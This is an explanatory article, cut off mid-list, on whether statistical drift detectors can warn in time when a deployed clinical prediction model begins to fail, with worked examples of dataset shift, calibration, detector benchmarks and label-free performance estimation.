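# Can Statistical Monitoring Warn in Time When a Deployed Prediction Model Starts to Fail?

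## What can change after a model is deployed, and what counts as a warning in time?

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of some event from a patient's hospital records. Suppose a hospital uses one on the day of admission to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 30 days. Developers fit the model to several years of past admissions, find that it does well on admissions they had held back, and connect it to the hospital's records system. Doctors then use the estimated risk to decide whom to watch more closely. After deployment, statistical monitoring software keeps checking the model by comparing its recent inputs, predictions and results with those of an earlier period, and raises an alarm when they differ too much.

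A good test result is evidence about future patients only to the extent that they resemble the test patients. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, call a single validation study a "snapshot" of one place, one period and one sample of patients. Populations age, laboratories buy new equipment, and doctors change how they treat patients. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, sort such changes into those in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Their best-known case is a sepsis alert that a Michigan hospital switched off in April 2020. A model can also lose accuracy when the patients have not changed. The supplement to Finlayson and colleagues' letter describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that abruptly became less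 accurate after a switch of data software, because the new software recorded identical measurements in a subtly different way.

### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the inputs (age, blood pressure, laboratory results), Y for the outcome (1 if the patient dies within 30 days, 0 if not) and f(X) for the model's prediction. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome, and it factors in two ways:

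P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Here P(X) is the mix of patients, P(Y|X) is the chance of death for a patient with given inputs, P(Y) is the overall death rate, and P(X|Y) is the mix of inputs among those who die and among those who survive. Shifts are usually named according to which of these factors changed and which stayed the same.

In a *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a nearby nursing home might start sending its residents to the hospital. The hospital then admits more 85-year-olds, but an 85-year-old with a given set of results has the same chance of dying as before.

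In a *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Epidemics are the standard example. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, trained on August patients, 0.1% of whom had the disease. In January it flags 5%. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more people have it. If the true rate has risen to 5%, the model's probabilities are far too low. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of pneumonia for every X-ray by about 53, so one that the model correctly scored at 10% in August should score about 85% in January. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) gives dengue as another example, since an outbreak raises the share of patients with the disease while its symptoms stay the same. The death model fits the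 definition less well, because a new disease may well change what dying patients look like on admission.

In a *concept shift*, which many papers call concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, after a new treatment arrives, patients with the same inputs as last year's die less often. Finlayson and colleagues' supplement cites a study of heart-disease risk predictions in England that became miscalibrated over the years, most plausibly because so many people had started taking statins.

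These definitions overlap. The pneumonia example shows that a label shift generally changes P(Y|X) as well, so it is also a concept shift under the broad definition above. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition of concept shift, in which P(X) must stay fixed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that label shift and covariate shift can overlap too unless one adds further conditions. A real event can also cause more than one change at once. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a consensus review from a working group at the UK medicines regulator, gives the example of Covid-19 vaccination, which lowered the frequency of disease and altered the relation between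 infection and death.

The distinction still matters for monitoring because the factors become visible at different times. The hospital can tabulate patients' ages on the day they arrive. But a treatment that changes only the chance of survival changes neither the model's inputs nor its predictions, so the hospital can't measure the effect until it knows which patients survived.

### Ranking and calibration

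Two measures of performance recur throughout the literature, and a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will die.

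Suppose the death model sorts 400 patients into four groups and predicts each group's death rate exactly. Then a new treatment halves the death rate in every group, and nobody tells the model's developers.

| Group (100 patients each) | Predicted risk | Deaths before the treatment | Deaths after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 4 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 10 | 5 |
| C | 20% | 20 | 10 |
| D | 40% | 40 | 20 |
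| All 400 | 74 deaths expected | 74 | 37 |
| Observed ÷ expected deaths | | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Every predicted risk is now twice the true risk, but the model still ranks the groups in the correct order. AUROC has fallen by only 0.02, and the inflated predictions did not cause the fall, since halving them all would make them correct again and leave AUROC at 0.72. AUROC is below 1 despite the correct ranking because most patients survive even in group D. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100 leaves AUROC unchanged, even though a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

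The error immediately affects doctors' decisions when they act on a risk threshold. If the hospital sends a senior doctor to every patient with a predicted risk of 20% or more, 200 of these patients get a visit, though only the 100 in group D still have a risk that high. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) discusses a very similar case involving two British heart-risk models with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

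Statisticians usually summarise calibration with an intercept and a slope. The intercept should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk overall, as in the last column of the table. The slope should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

The type of shift affects which measure changes, as Van Amsterdam (2024) explains in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. AUROC compares the predictions of patients who died with those of patients who survived, so it depends on P(X|Y), and a pure label shift disrupts calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged. Calibration depends on P(Y|X), so a pure covariate shift leaves a perfectly calibrated model calibrated, though its AUROC may rise or fall. A model that is not perfectly calibrated lacks this protection.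 If the death model was always poor for patients over 90, an older intake will expose the problem. Van Amsterdam's check against published heart-disease models only partly supports the theory. Prognostic models varied more in AUROC than diagnostic ones when other researchers retested them, but only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, so the comparison is weak.

A falling AUROC may mean only that patients have become more alike and so harder to rank. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues report a validation of 104 heart-disease models in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of the loss came from more uniform patients. Calibration can also worsen while AUROC stays steady. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compared seven modelling methods for predicting death within 30 days and kidney injury in US Veterans Affairs admissions. Ranking held up with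 all seven, but calibration deteriorated.

### When a shift does harm

Plenty of shifts do no damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should depend on whether performance has dropped and not on which factor of the distribution moved. They choose a loss (for instance, 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one), write R for its expected value, and call a shift harmful when

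R(new data) > R(reference data) + ε

where ε is a tolerance that the user fixes in advance. Anything smaller counts as benign. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) likewise defines harm by the model's errors, whatever kind of shift produced them. Dolin and colleagues propose two separate tests, one for whether the data have changed and another for whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount.

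The definition's usefulness depends on choices such as how to average the loss. Where data keep drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas average the loss over all cases since monitoring began, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does the same. Earlier good performance then delays the detection of a new failure. If a model's error rate is 10% over its first 10,000 patients and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 10,000 patients to reach a limit set five percentage points above the original rate. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point.

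No single tolerance suits every use. Rotalinti and colleagues note that large changes in performance may not matter clinically, while small ones sometimes do. They also describe a covariate shift that leaves the model's ranking intact but pushes many more patients over the treatment threshold. That shift may be benign by the formula above but still be a problem for the ward that has to treat the extra patients. Dolin and colleagues warn that an average over all patients can hide a failure in one group.

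### What counts as a warning in time

To measure harm directly, the hospital needs *outcome labels*, the true results against which it later checks the predictions. The time between a prediction and its label is the *label delay*. For the death model it is 30 days, because the hospital cannot record a patient admitted on 1 March as a 30-day survivor until 31 March. Deaths become known sooner, so an analyst who scores the model on the labels received so far will count the patients who died but leave out many who survived. In other settings, as Dolin and colleagues point out, labels are expensive or never arrive.

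The monitor also needs a *reference window*, the period whose data count as normal. If the window covers only summer months, an ordinary winter will look like a shift. The failure itself will look normal if the window already includes it.

A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when nothing relevant has changed, and repeated checking makes one more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every week on fresh, independent data, has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore require that the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm stay below a fixed level, however long monitoring goes on. Another convention is to report the average time to a false alarm.

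*Detection delay* is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. Requiring stronger evidence to avoid false alarms usually lengthens it. If the new treatment arrives on 1 March and the hospital admits the 400 patients in the table above during that month, it has all their labels by 30 April. It expected 74 deaths and counted 37, about five standard deviations too few, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. A hospital with a tenth of the admissions would expect 7.4 deaths and see about 3.7, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations. It would need about three and a half months of admissions to reach three standard deviations, plus the label delay.

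Detection alone does not make a warning. An alarm deserves that name if it meets three conditions:

1. The signal moved before people had noticed the problem by other means, or before much harm had built up.
2. It stood out from ordinary variation, at a rate of false alarms that the staff could tolerate.
3. Someone could have acted on it.

Whether a warning comes in time depends on its date and on whether users have already noticed the problem. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, observe that users may spot a failing tool before a performance monitor does. Dolin and colleagues worry that much harm will have happened by the time clinicians notice. A fair reconstruction of a past failure can use only the data that had arrived by the day in question, which excludes any labels that were still delayed.

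Hindsight is the main danger with the second condition, because almost any chart shows some movement before a known failure that could later be mistaken for a warning. Davis and colleagues plotted the monthly ratio of observed to expected readmissions for a model in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The ratio fluctuated without a significant trend for two and a half years, then may have started to decline in the final year. They could not say whether that meant worsening calibration or better care. Someone who had set a limit in advance, based on the earlier months, would at least know how often the ratio crosses it in normal times.

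Whether anyone can act on an alarm depends partly on whether they can tell what caused it. Vanderbilt also runs a model of suicide risk, and Davis and colleagues tracked how many patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 before an abrupt jump in February 2021 and 136 after it. A monitor would easily have caught the change, but retraining the model would have been the wrong response, because the medical center had begun applying it to a much broader population. Among the original patients, the figure was still 22. Ownership can also limit the response, because a hospital that licenses a model from a vendor may have no right to recalibrate it. In that case, even after an early and correct alarm, the hospital can only switch the model off or wait for the vendor.

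## How do detectors work that see only inputs and predictions?

The death model's outcome labels take up to 30 days to arrive, so a monitor that needs only inputs and predictions could warn weeks earlier. Banks can have an even longer wait. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that a bank predicting defaults over the next 12 months can't fully check its model until the year is over. In the meantime, the bank checks whether its customers still resemble those on whom it built the model.

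Most of these detectors take the data from the reference window and a recent batch, calculate a number for how far apart they are, and raise an alarm if that number crosses a limit. In a *two-sample test*, the limit is usually set on the p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if both sets of data came from the same distribution. Raising an alarm whenever p falls below 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% per test. The methods differ mainly in what they compare.

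### Comparing one input at a time

The *population stability index* (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where it is the most widely used measure. The analyst sorts patients into groups, such as age bands, and compares the share q_j of reference patients in group j with the share P_j of recent patients:

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

Identical shares give a value of 0. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for a substantial change at 0.2 instead.

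Suppose that 50% of the hospital's reference patients were under 65, 30% were 65 to 79, and 20% were 80 or over. Then the nursing home starts sending its residents, and the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is (−0.10) × ln(0.8) + 0 + 0.10 × ln(1.5), or about 0.06. This counts as no substantial change under the customary limits, even though the share of the oldest patients has risen by half.

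These limits are also the same however many patients there are. Du Pisanie and colleagues cite work showing that, when nothing has changed, a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution. So with k groups, m recent patients and a very large reference window, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (k − 1)/m. With ten groups, that is 0.18 for 50 patients, almost at the alarm limit, and 0.002 for 5,000 patients. The index also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one period but not in the other.

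Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, counted the resulting false alarms on a standard income dataset with 14 features. Singh drew a random batch from the reference data on each of 30 simulated days, so every alarm was false. With a limit of 0.2 and 50 people a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. It did so on 29 days with 100 people, on about 12 with 150, and on fewer than 2 with 200. This is a small experiment on one dataset, but it is relevant to places with few cases, such as a hospital ward that admits 50 patients a week.

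The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (KS test) needs no groups. For every value z of an input, it compares the share of reference patients at or below z with the share of recent patients at or below z, and takes the largest gap:

Z = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_recent(z)|

If 50% of reference patients were 70 or younger but only 38% of recent ones are, the gap at age 70 is 0.12. The p-value also depends on the sample size. With a very large reference window, a gap of 0.12 is significant at the 5% level for 400 recent patients but not for 100.

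A model with 20 inputs needs 20 such tests. If the inputs are independent and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, so a test raises an alarm only if p < 0.0025. This keeps the overall rate at or below 5% but makes real changes harder to detect. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, point out that the correction is too strict when inputs are correlated. Their clearest example is a model that outputs a probability for "yes" and another for "no". The two always sum to 1, so testing both adds no information, but the correction still halves the false-alarm rate permitted for each test.

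Tests on single inputs also miss changes in how the inputs combine. For example, high creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, might once have occurred mostly in old patients and now occur mostly in young ones. If the overall distributions of age and creatinine stay the same, neither KS test will detect the change.

### Comparing all inputs together

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole patients. It starts from a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two patients are. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical patients and close to 0 for very different ones. The software averages this similarity over pairs of patients:

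MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the new patients come from the same distribution as the old, a mixed pair is on average as similar as any other pair, and the sum is close to zero. To find out how large a sum chance could produce, the software pools all the patients, randomly divides them into "old" and "new", recalculates the sum, and repeats this many times. It raises an alarm if the original sum exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patients, so 2,000 patients make about two million pairs.

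MMD can detect the change in the creatinine example, at least with enough data. But it may miss a change in only one of many inputs. When Singh shifted only people's ages, by up to 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days, while MMD with its default settings hardly ever did.

A *domain classifier* is a second model that learns to tell old data from new. The analyst labels each patient "reference" or "recent", trains the classifier on half of them, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier will do no better than chance on average. Suppose the test half has 100 patients from each period, and the classifier labels 116 of the 200 correctly. Chance would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a result this good would be unusual if nothing had changed. The analyst can then look at the patients the classifier most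 confidently labelled "recent", which may help to explain the change. The drawbacks are that half the data goes into training and that every new batch needs a new classifier.

### Testing the model's own outputs

*Black-box shift detection*, which Lipton and colleagues introduced, applies a two-sample test to the predictions f(X) rather than the inputs. This reduces dozens of columns, or the thousands of pixels in an X-ray, to one number per patient. The model is fixed, so if the distribution of its predictions has changed, the inputs must have changed too. But the inputs can also change without changing that distribution. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two customer attributes that shift in opposite directions and leave the average predicted risk where it was.

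The method has a stronger justification under a pure label shift. Lipton and colleagues prove that in this case the frequency of outcomes has changed if and only if the distribution of predictions has changed. For a yes/no model, the main condition is that the model flags sick patients at a different rate from healthy ones.

The size of the change then gives an estimate of the new prevalence. Take a model that flags 80% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and 10% of those who don't (its false positive rate). If π is the share of patients with the disease,

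share flagged = 0.80 × π + 0.10 × (1 − π)

At a prevalence of 10%, the model flags 0.08 + 0.09 = 17% of patients. Suppose it now flags 24%. If π is the new prevalence, then 0.24 = 0.10 + 0.70π, so π = 0.14/0.70 = 20%. The hospital can calculate that prevalence has doubled without any new diagnoses. For more than two outcomes, the same calculation uses a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true outcome. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) describes the standard version, in which the matrix comes entirely from the original data.

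The weaker the model, the less precise the prevalence estimate. With 1,000 recent patients, the flagged share of 24% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.70 raises that to 1.9 points for the prevalence, even if the two error rates are known exactly. For a weak model with 30% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate, the divisor would be 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, so a one-point error in the flagged share would become a ten-point error in the prevalence.

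The larger problem is assuming that sensitivity and the false positive rate have stayed the same. Suppose that prevalence is still 10%, but the hospital has bought a new scanner whose images the model is slightly more likely to classify as disease. If the false positive rate rises from 10% to 17.8%, the model again flags 24% of patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | Reference period | Outbreak | New scanner |
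|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Have it and are flagged | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| Don't have it but are flagged | 90 | 80 | 160 |
| All flagged | 170 | 240 | 240 |
| Share of flagged patients who have it | 47% | 67% | 33% |

The formula gives a prevalence of 20% in both of the last two columns, but the true prevalence in the scanner column is 10%. The standard correction for a rise from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds in every prediction by 2.25. This is right for the outbreak, but it would further inflate the predictions that the scanner has already made too high. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example from banking. When a new lender checks everyone's credit record for marketing purposes, a model that counts recent credit checks rates all these people as riskier, although their real risk is the same.

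The flagged share alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because it gives one equation with three unknowns. A few outcome labels would be enough to tell them apart. If doctors followed up 60 flagged patients, they would find about 40 with the disease after an outbreak and about 20 after the change of scanner.

### Which detector works best?

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) reports the comparison of detectors that shaped later work. The researchers used two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10, and altered the test sets in ten ways. They added random noise to some images, rotated, shifted and enlarged others, and in some trials removed many of the images of one class. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The detectors then tested for a change at a 5% significance level, using between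 10 and 10,000 test images.

The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each method detected. The best method was a version of black-box shift detection that applies a KS test with Bonferroni correction to the predicted probability of each class. The second-best method used a neural network with random weights to compress each image, then applied MMD.

| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
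|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | not run |
| KS tests on compressed images | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The winning method's success surprised the field, because it was designed for label shift and most of these shifts were of other kinds. It was still far from reliable. With 1,000 images, it detected only 40% of the cases in which part of a class had gone missing, the nearest thing in the experiment to a pure label shift. Even with 10,000 images, it detected the weakest noise in only 10% of cases. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) has since reproduced the KS and MMD detection rates with an average error of 0.03 to 0.05.

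Most hospital prediction models use tables of measurements, and detectors rank differently on this kind of data. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt ran a similar comparison on 21 tabular datasets with up to 2,000 rows per test. On average, the domain classifier and plain KS tests on the inputs did nearly as well as the best method, which combined input tests with black-box detection. Input tests were better at detecting changes in the features, while black-box detection was better at detecting changes in the frequency of outcomes. Black-box detection also lost power when the underlying model predicted poorly, which is when monitoring is most needed.

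### Results on real data streams

Experimenters know when simulated damage began, but in real data the starting point is rarely known. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, tested seven detectors on eleven real streams and could score detection directly on only one, a stream of insect recordings with five known abrupt changes. D3, a type of domain classifier, missed 60% of the changes but got the best overall score because it raised a false alarm only about once in 20,700 observations. Another detector, BNDM, missed no changes but raised a false alarm about once in 4,900 observations. Both results are optimistic because they come from the best of many settings tried on the same stream.

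For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to judge detectors indirectly, by the accuracy of a classifier that starts learning afresh after each alarm. This rewards frequent alarms, whether or not anything has changed, because each one makes the classifier relearn from recent data. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, therefore compared D3 and IBDD, another detector that did well in such tests, with a classifier that simply restarts on a fixed schedule. They ranked 22 methods by accuracy on eleven streams, with 1 as the best rank:

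| Median rank | Simple Bayesian classifier | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Never restarts | 17 | 13 |
| Restarts on a schedule | 12 | 13 |
| Restarts when IBDD raises an alarm | 10 | 11 |
| Restarts when D3 raises an alarm (better version) | 9 | 9 |

Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that drift detection is "ill-posed" because nobody can verify most alarms and because the choice of time window partly determines what counts as a change. Their strongest evidence is that a random forest (a large set of decision trees) that periodically retrained on all past data, without a detector, reached a median rank of 3. But that comparison changes the type of model as well as the detector. When the type of model is the same, the detectors beat scheduled retraining by a few ranks. Every method in the experiment also received its outcome labels promptly, so the results provide little evidence about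 how useful an alarm is while labels are still missing.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets. Most of the 14 detectors they tested track the model's errors and so need labels, but one, ABCD(X), uses only the inputs. It ranked first on every dataset when the researchers abruptly scrambled the order of the input columns. When they swapped the labels of one class, its average rank was 13.1 out of 14, as expected, because the inputs had not changed.

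ABCD(X) also ranked 13.1 when one class became rarer, and 12.7 when all rows with a high value of some feature disappeared. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute the first result to the method's inability to observe the outcome. But if the classes differ in their inputs, making one rarer also changes the mix of inputs, and removing rows with high values certainly does. In these cases, the detector failed to use information that was available in the inputs.

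Pullu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, ran the largest test. They inserted changes into a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds Trendyol's recommendation system. A fast approximation of MMD detected 80.4% of the strong changes, with a false positive rate of 3.2%. KS tests on the separate columns raised an alarm every time, even when nothing had been changed, because some columns behaved like identification numbers and always differed between samples. No method was reliable when the change altered fewer than 0.6% of the rows. The tests also used an artificial outcome column that the team had constructed for the benchmark, which made detection somewhat easier.

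Detectors can also miss a decline. In a simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the precision of a mental-health classifier (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the monitors without labels gave a reliable signal, though they covered all 22 inputs.

### Why so many alarms are harmless

A two-sample test measures the evidence that two sets of data differ. With enough data, that evidence becomes overwhelming even for differences too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank with 100,000 customers, of whom 50% were men when it built its model and 50.5% are men now. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which would clearly raise an alarm, but PSI is only 0.0001. So of the two most common methods, PSI fails with small batches and significance tests fail with very large ones. One remedy is to decide in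 advance how large a change would matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a measure that compares the largest relative change in any group's share with a tolerance chosen by the bank. The bank can set a stricter tolerance for models with more money at stake.

Monitoring many inputs can cause unnecessary alarms even after a Bonferroni correction. The correction limits alarms due to chance, but not alarms about real changes in inputs that the model barely uses. If a laboratory starts rounding one of 200 measurements differently, the test on that column will detect the change, even though the predictions may hardly move. Testing the model's outputs avoids many of these alarms but misses input changes whose effects on the outputs cancel out.

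Seasonal shifts in the inputs are real changes too, so a reference window that covers only summer can cause an alarm every winter. A longer window helps, as does comparing each month with the same month of the previous year, though that requires several years of data from before any failure. Repeating the test every week adds false alarms, and a later section covers methods that account for this.

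Alarm limits are usually set on randomly split data, which hides seasonal variation. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, for instance, split the reference data at random 100 times and choose a limit that these splits cross only 5% of the time. Each half then mixes summer and winter patients, so the halves are more alike than two successive months would be. Cerqueira and colleagues likewise shuffled their datasets before inserting changes, and they acknowledge that this removes seasonal patterns. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) measures the effect of shuffling on detectors designed for streams with late labels. On two real streams in their original order, limits set on shuffled data produced false alarm rates of 68% to 99%, although some of these alarms reflected real drift of a kind not under test. Limits set on data in the original order eliminated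 the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all the changes they were supposed to find.

Even a large, lasting and genuine shift may leave the model's accuracy intact. Rabanser and colleagues found one in MNIST itself, whose training and test images researchers had long treated as a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a KS test put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at less than one in a billion. The classifier remained accurate anyway. It also remained accurate when they trained it on photographs of objects from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector meant to avoid alarms about such harmless shifts in recent models that come already trained for tabular data. The detector retrains part of the model to contradict its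 original predictions on a new batch, while keeping it accurate on some labelled reference cases, and raises an alarm if this is unusually easy. On 14 datasets, it did at least as well as existing detectors on harmful shifts and raised markedly fewer false alarms on harmless ones.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones: get true labels for the cases that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, and check the model's errors on those. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the test images. The method suits X-rays, which a radiologist can label on the day they arrive. It is less useful for the death model, because even a small number of labels would arrive late.

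## Can concept shift be detected without fresh outcomes?

In the weeks after a change, the hospital has the death model's inputs and predictions but few outcomes. If the change is a pure concept shift, in which P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, no test on the inputs and predictions alone can detect it.

### The impossibility argument

Suppose the hospital admits 1,000 patients a month. The model correctly gives 500 of them a 10% risk of dying within 30 days and the other 500 a 30% risk, so about 200 die. Then a resistant infection starts to spread on the wards, and the true risk in the second group rises to 60%. About 350 patients a month now die. But patients catch the infection after admission, so they still arrive with the same mix of ages, blood pressures and laboratory results, and the model still scores 500 at 10% and 500 at 30%.

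The failure to detect this has nothing to do with the choice of test:

1. A detector is a rule that takes the reference data and a new batch of inputs and predictions, and returns either "alarm" or "no alarm".
2. The model is fixed and calculates its predictions from the inputs. If P(X) has not changed, the inputs and predictions together have the same distribution as before.
3. A rule applied to data from the same distribution returns "alarm" equally often. The chance of an alarm after the change therefore equals the chance before it, which is the false-alarm rate.

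A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will still raise an alarm on only 5% of batches, even though deaths have risen by three quarters. Using larger batches or pooling many months of data doesn't help. A more sensitive setting increases the alarm rate equally before and after the infection.

With outcomes, the hospital could detect the shift quickly. Among 20 patients from the second group, it would expect 6 deaths and see about 12, a gap of nearly three standard deviations. It would have to check calibration, though, because AUROC improves from 0.66 to 0.77 as the two groups' risks move apart.

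*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that even someone who knew the old P(X, Y) and the new P(X) exactly could not work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy without assumptions that determine the new P(Y|X). No single method therefore works for every kind of shift, even when the inputs do change. Suppose that next month the model scores 400 patients at 10% and 600 at 30%. If this is a covariate shift, both risks are still correct and about 220 patients will die. If it is a label shift, the mix of scores stays fixed among those who die (75% from the higher group) and among survivors (about 44%). The new death rate π must then satisfy 0.75π + 0.4375(1 − π) = 0.60, so π is 52% and about 520 patients will die.

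| Per 1,000 patients | Reference period | Ward infection | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored at 10% | 500 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Scored at 30% | 500 | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| Deaths expected from the scores | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Actual deaths | 200 | 350 | 220 | 520 |
| Accuracy at a 50% threshold | 80% | 65% | 78% | 48% |

Without outcomes, the hospital has only the first three rows, in which the first two columns are identical and so are the last two. (At a 50% threshold the model predicts that everyone will survive, so its accuracy is simply the survival rate.)

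Every method that estimates performance without new labels therefore assumes that something has stayed the same. The label-shift methods in the previous section assume that P(X|Y) is stable. They detect one form of concept shift in the broad sense, but only because a label shift also changes the mix of inputs. The ward infection breaks their assumption because it raises the higher-risk group's share of deaths from 75% to 86%. The scores have not changed, so the formula still gives a death rate of 20%, when the true rate is 35%.

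*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) loosens the assumption. Its "sparse joint shift" allows the frequency of outcomes and a few inputs to change together, as long as the other inputs keep the same relationship to the outcome and those few inputs. A change in risk still goes undetected if the distribution of the inputs stays the same.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

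If a model's probabilities are correct, they can be used to estimate its accuracy without outcomes. A prediction of survival is right with probability 0.9 for a patient at 10% risk and 0.7 for a patient at 30%. Averaging these probabilities over all patients in the reference month gives 80%, which is the true accuracy. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that this *average confidence* is an unbiased estimate of accuracy and converges on the true value as the batch grows, provided the model is calibrated on the current data. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives a short proof for each predicted class. If the model is calibrated, a share s of the cases with confidence s are correct, so the average confidence equals the share of correct predictions.

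After the ward infection, the model's average confidence is still 80%, but its accuracy is 65%. It is no longer calibrated, and monitoring can't detect that without outcomes.

*Confidence-based performance estimation* (CBPE) extends the idea to other measures of performance. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas. If p is a patient's predicted risk and t the threshold for flagging a patient, then

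- expected true positives = the sum of p over patients with p ≥ t
- expected false positives = the sum of (1 − p) over the same patients
- expected false negatives = the sum of p over patients with p < t
- expected true negatives = the sum of (1 − p) over those patients

At a threshold of 20%, the death model produces 150 true positives, 350 false positives, 50 false negatives and 450 true negatives in the reference month. An analyst can calculate precision, sensitivity and other metrics from these four counts. CBPE gives the same counts after the infection, although there are actually 300 true positives and 200 false positives.

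Calibration can also fail under a covariate shift, which developers can do something about. Suppose that among patients scored at 10%, three quarters are under 80 and die at a rate of 8%, while the rest are older and die at a rate of 16%. The average is 10%, so the score is calibrated. If the nursing home's residents raise the older share of this group to half, the group's true risk rises to 12%, but its score is still 10%.

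Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this with a method called PAPE (probabilistic adaptive performance estimation). It has four steps:

1. Train a domain classifier, as in the previous section, on the reference patients and the new ones.
2. Use its output to give each reference patient a weight, which is higher for kinds of patient that have become more common. In the example, older patients get a weight of 2 and younger ones 0.67.
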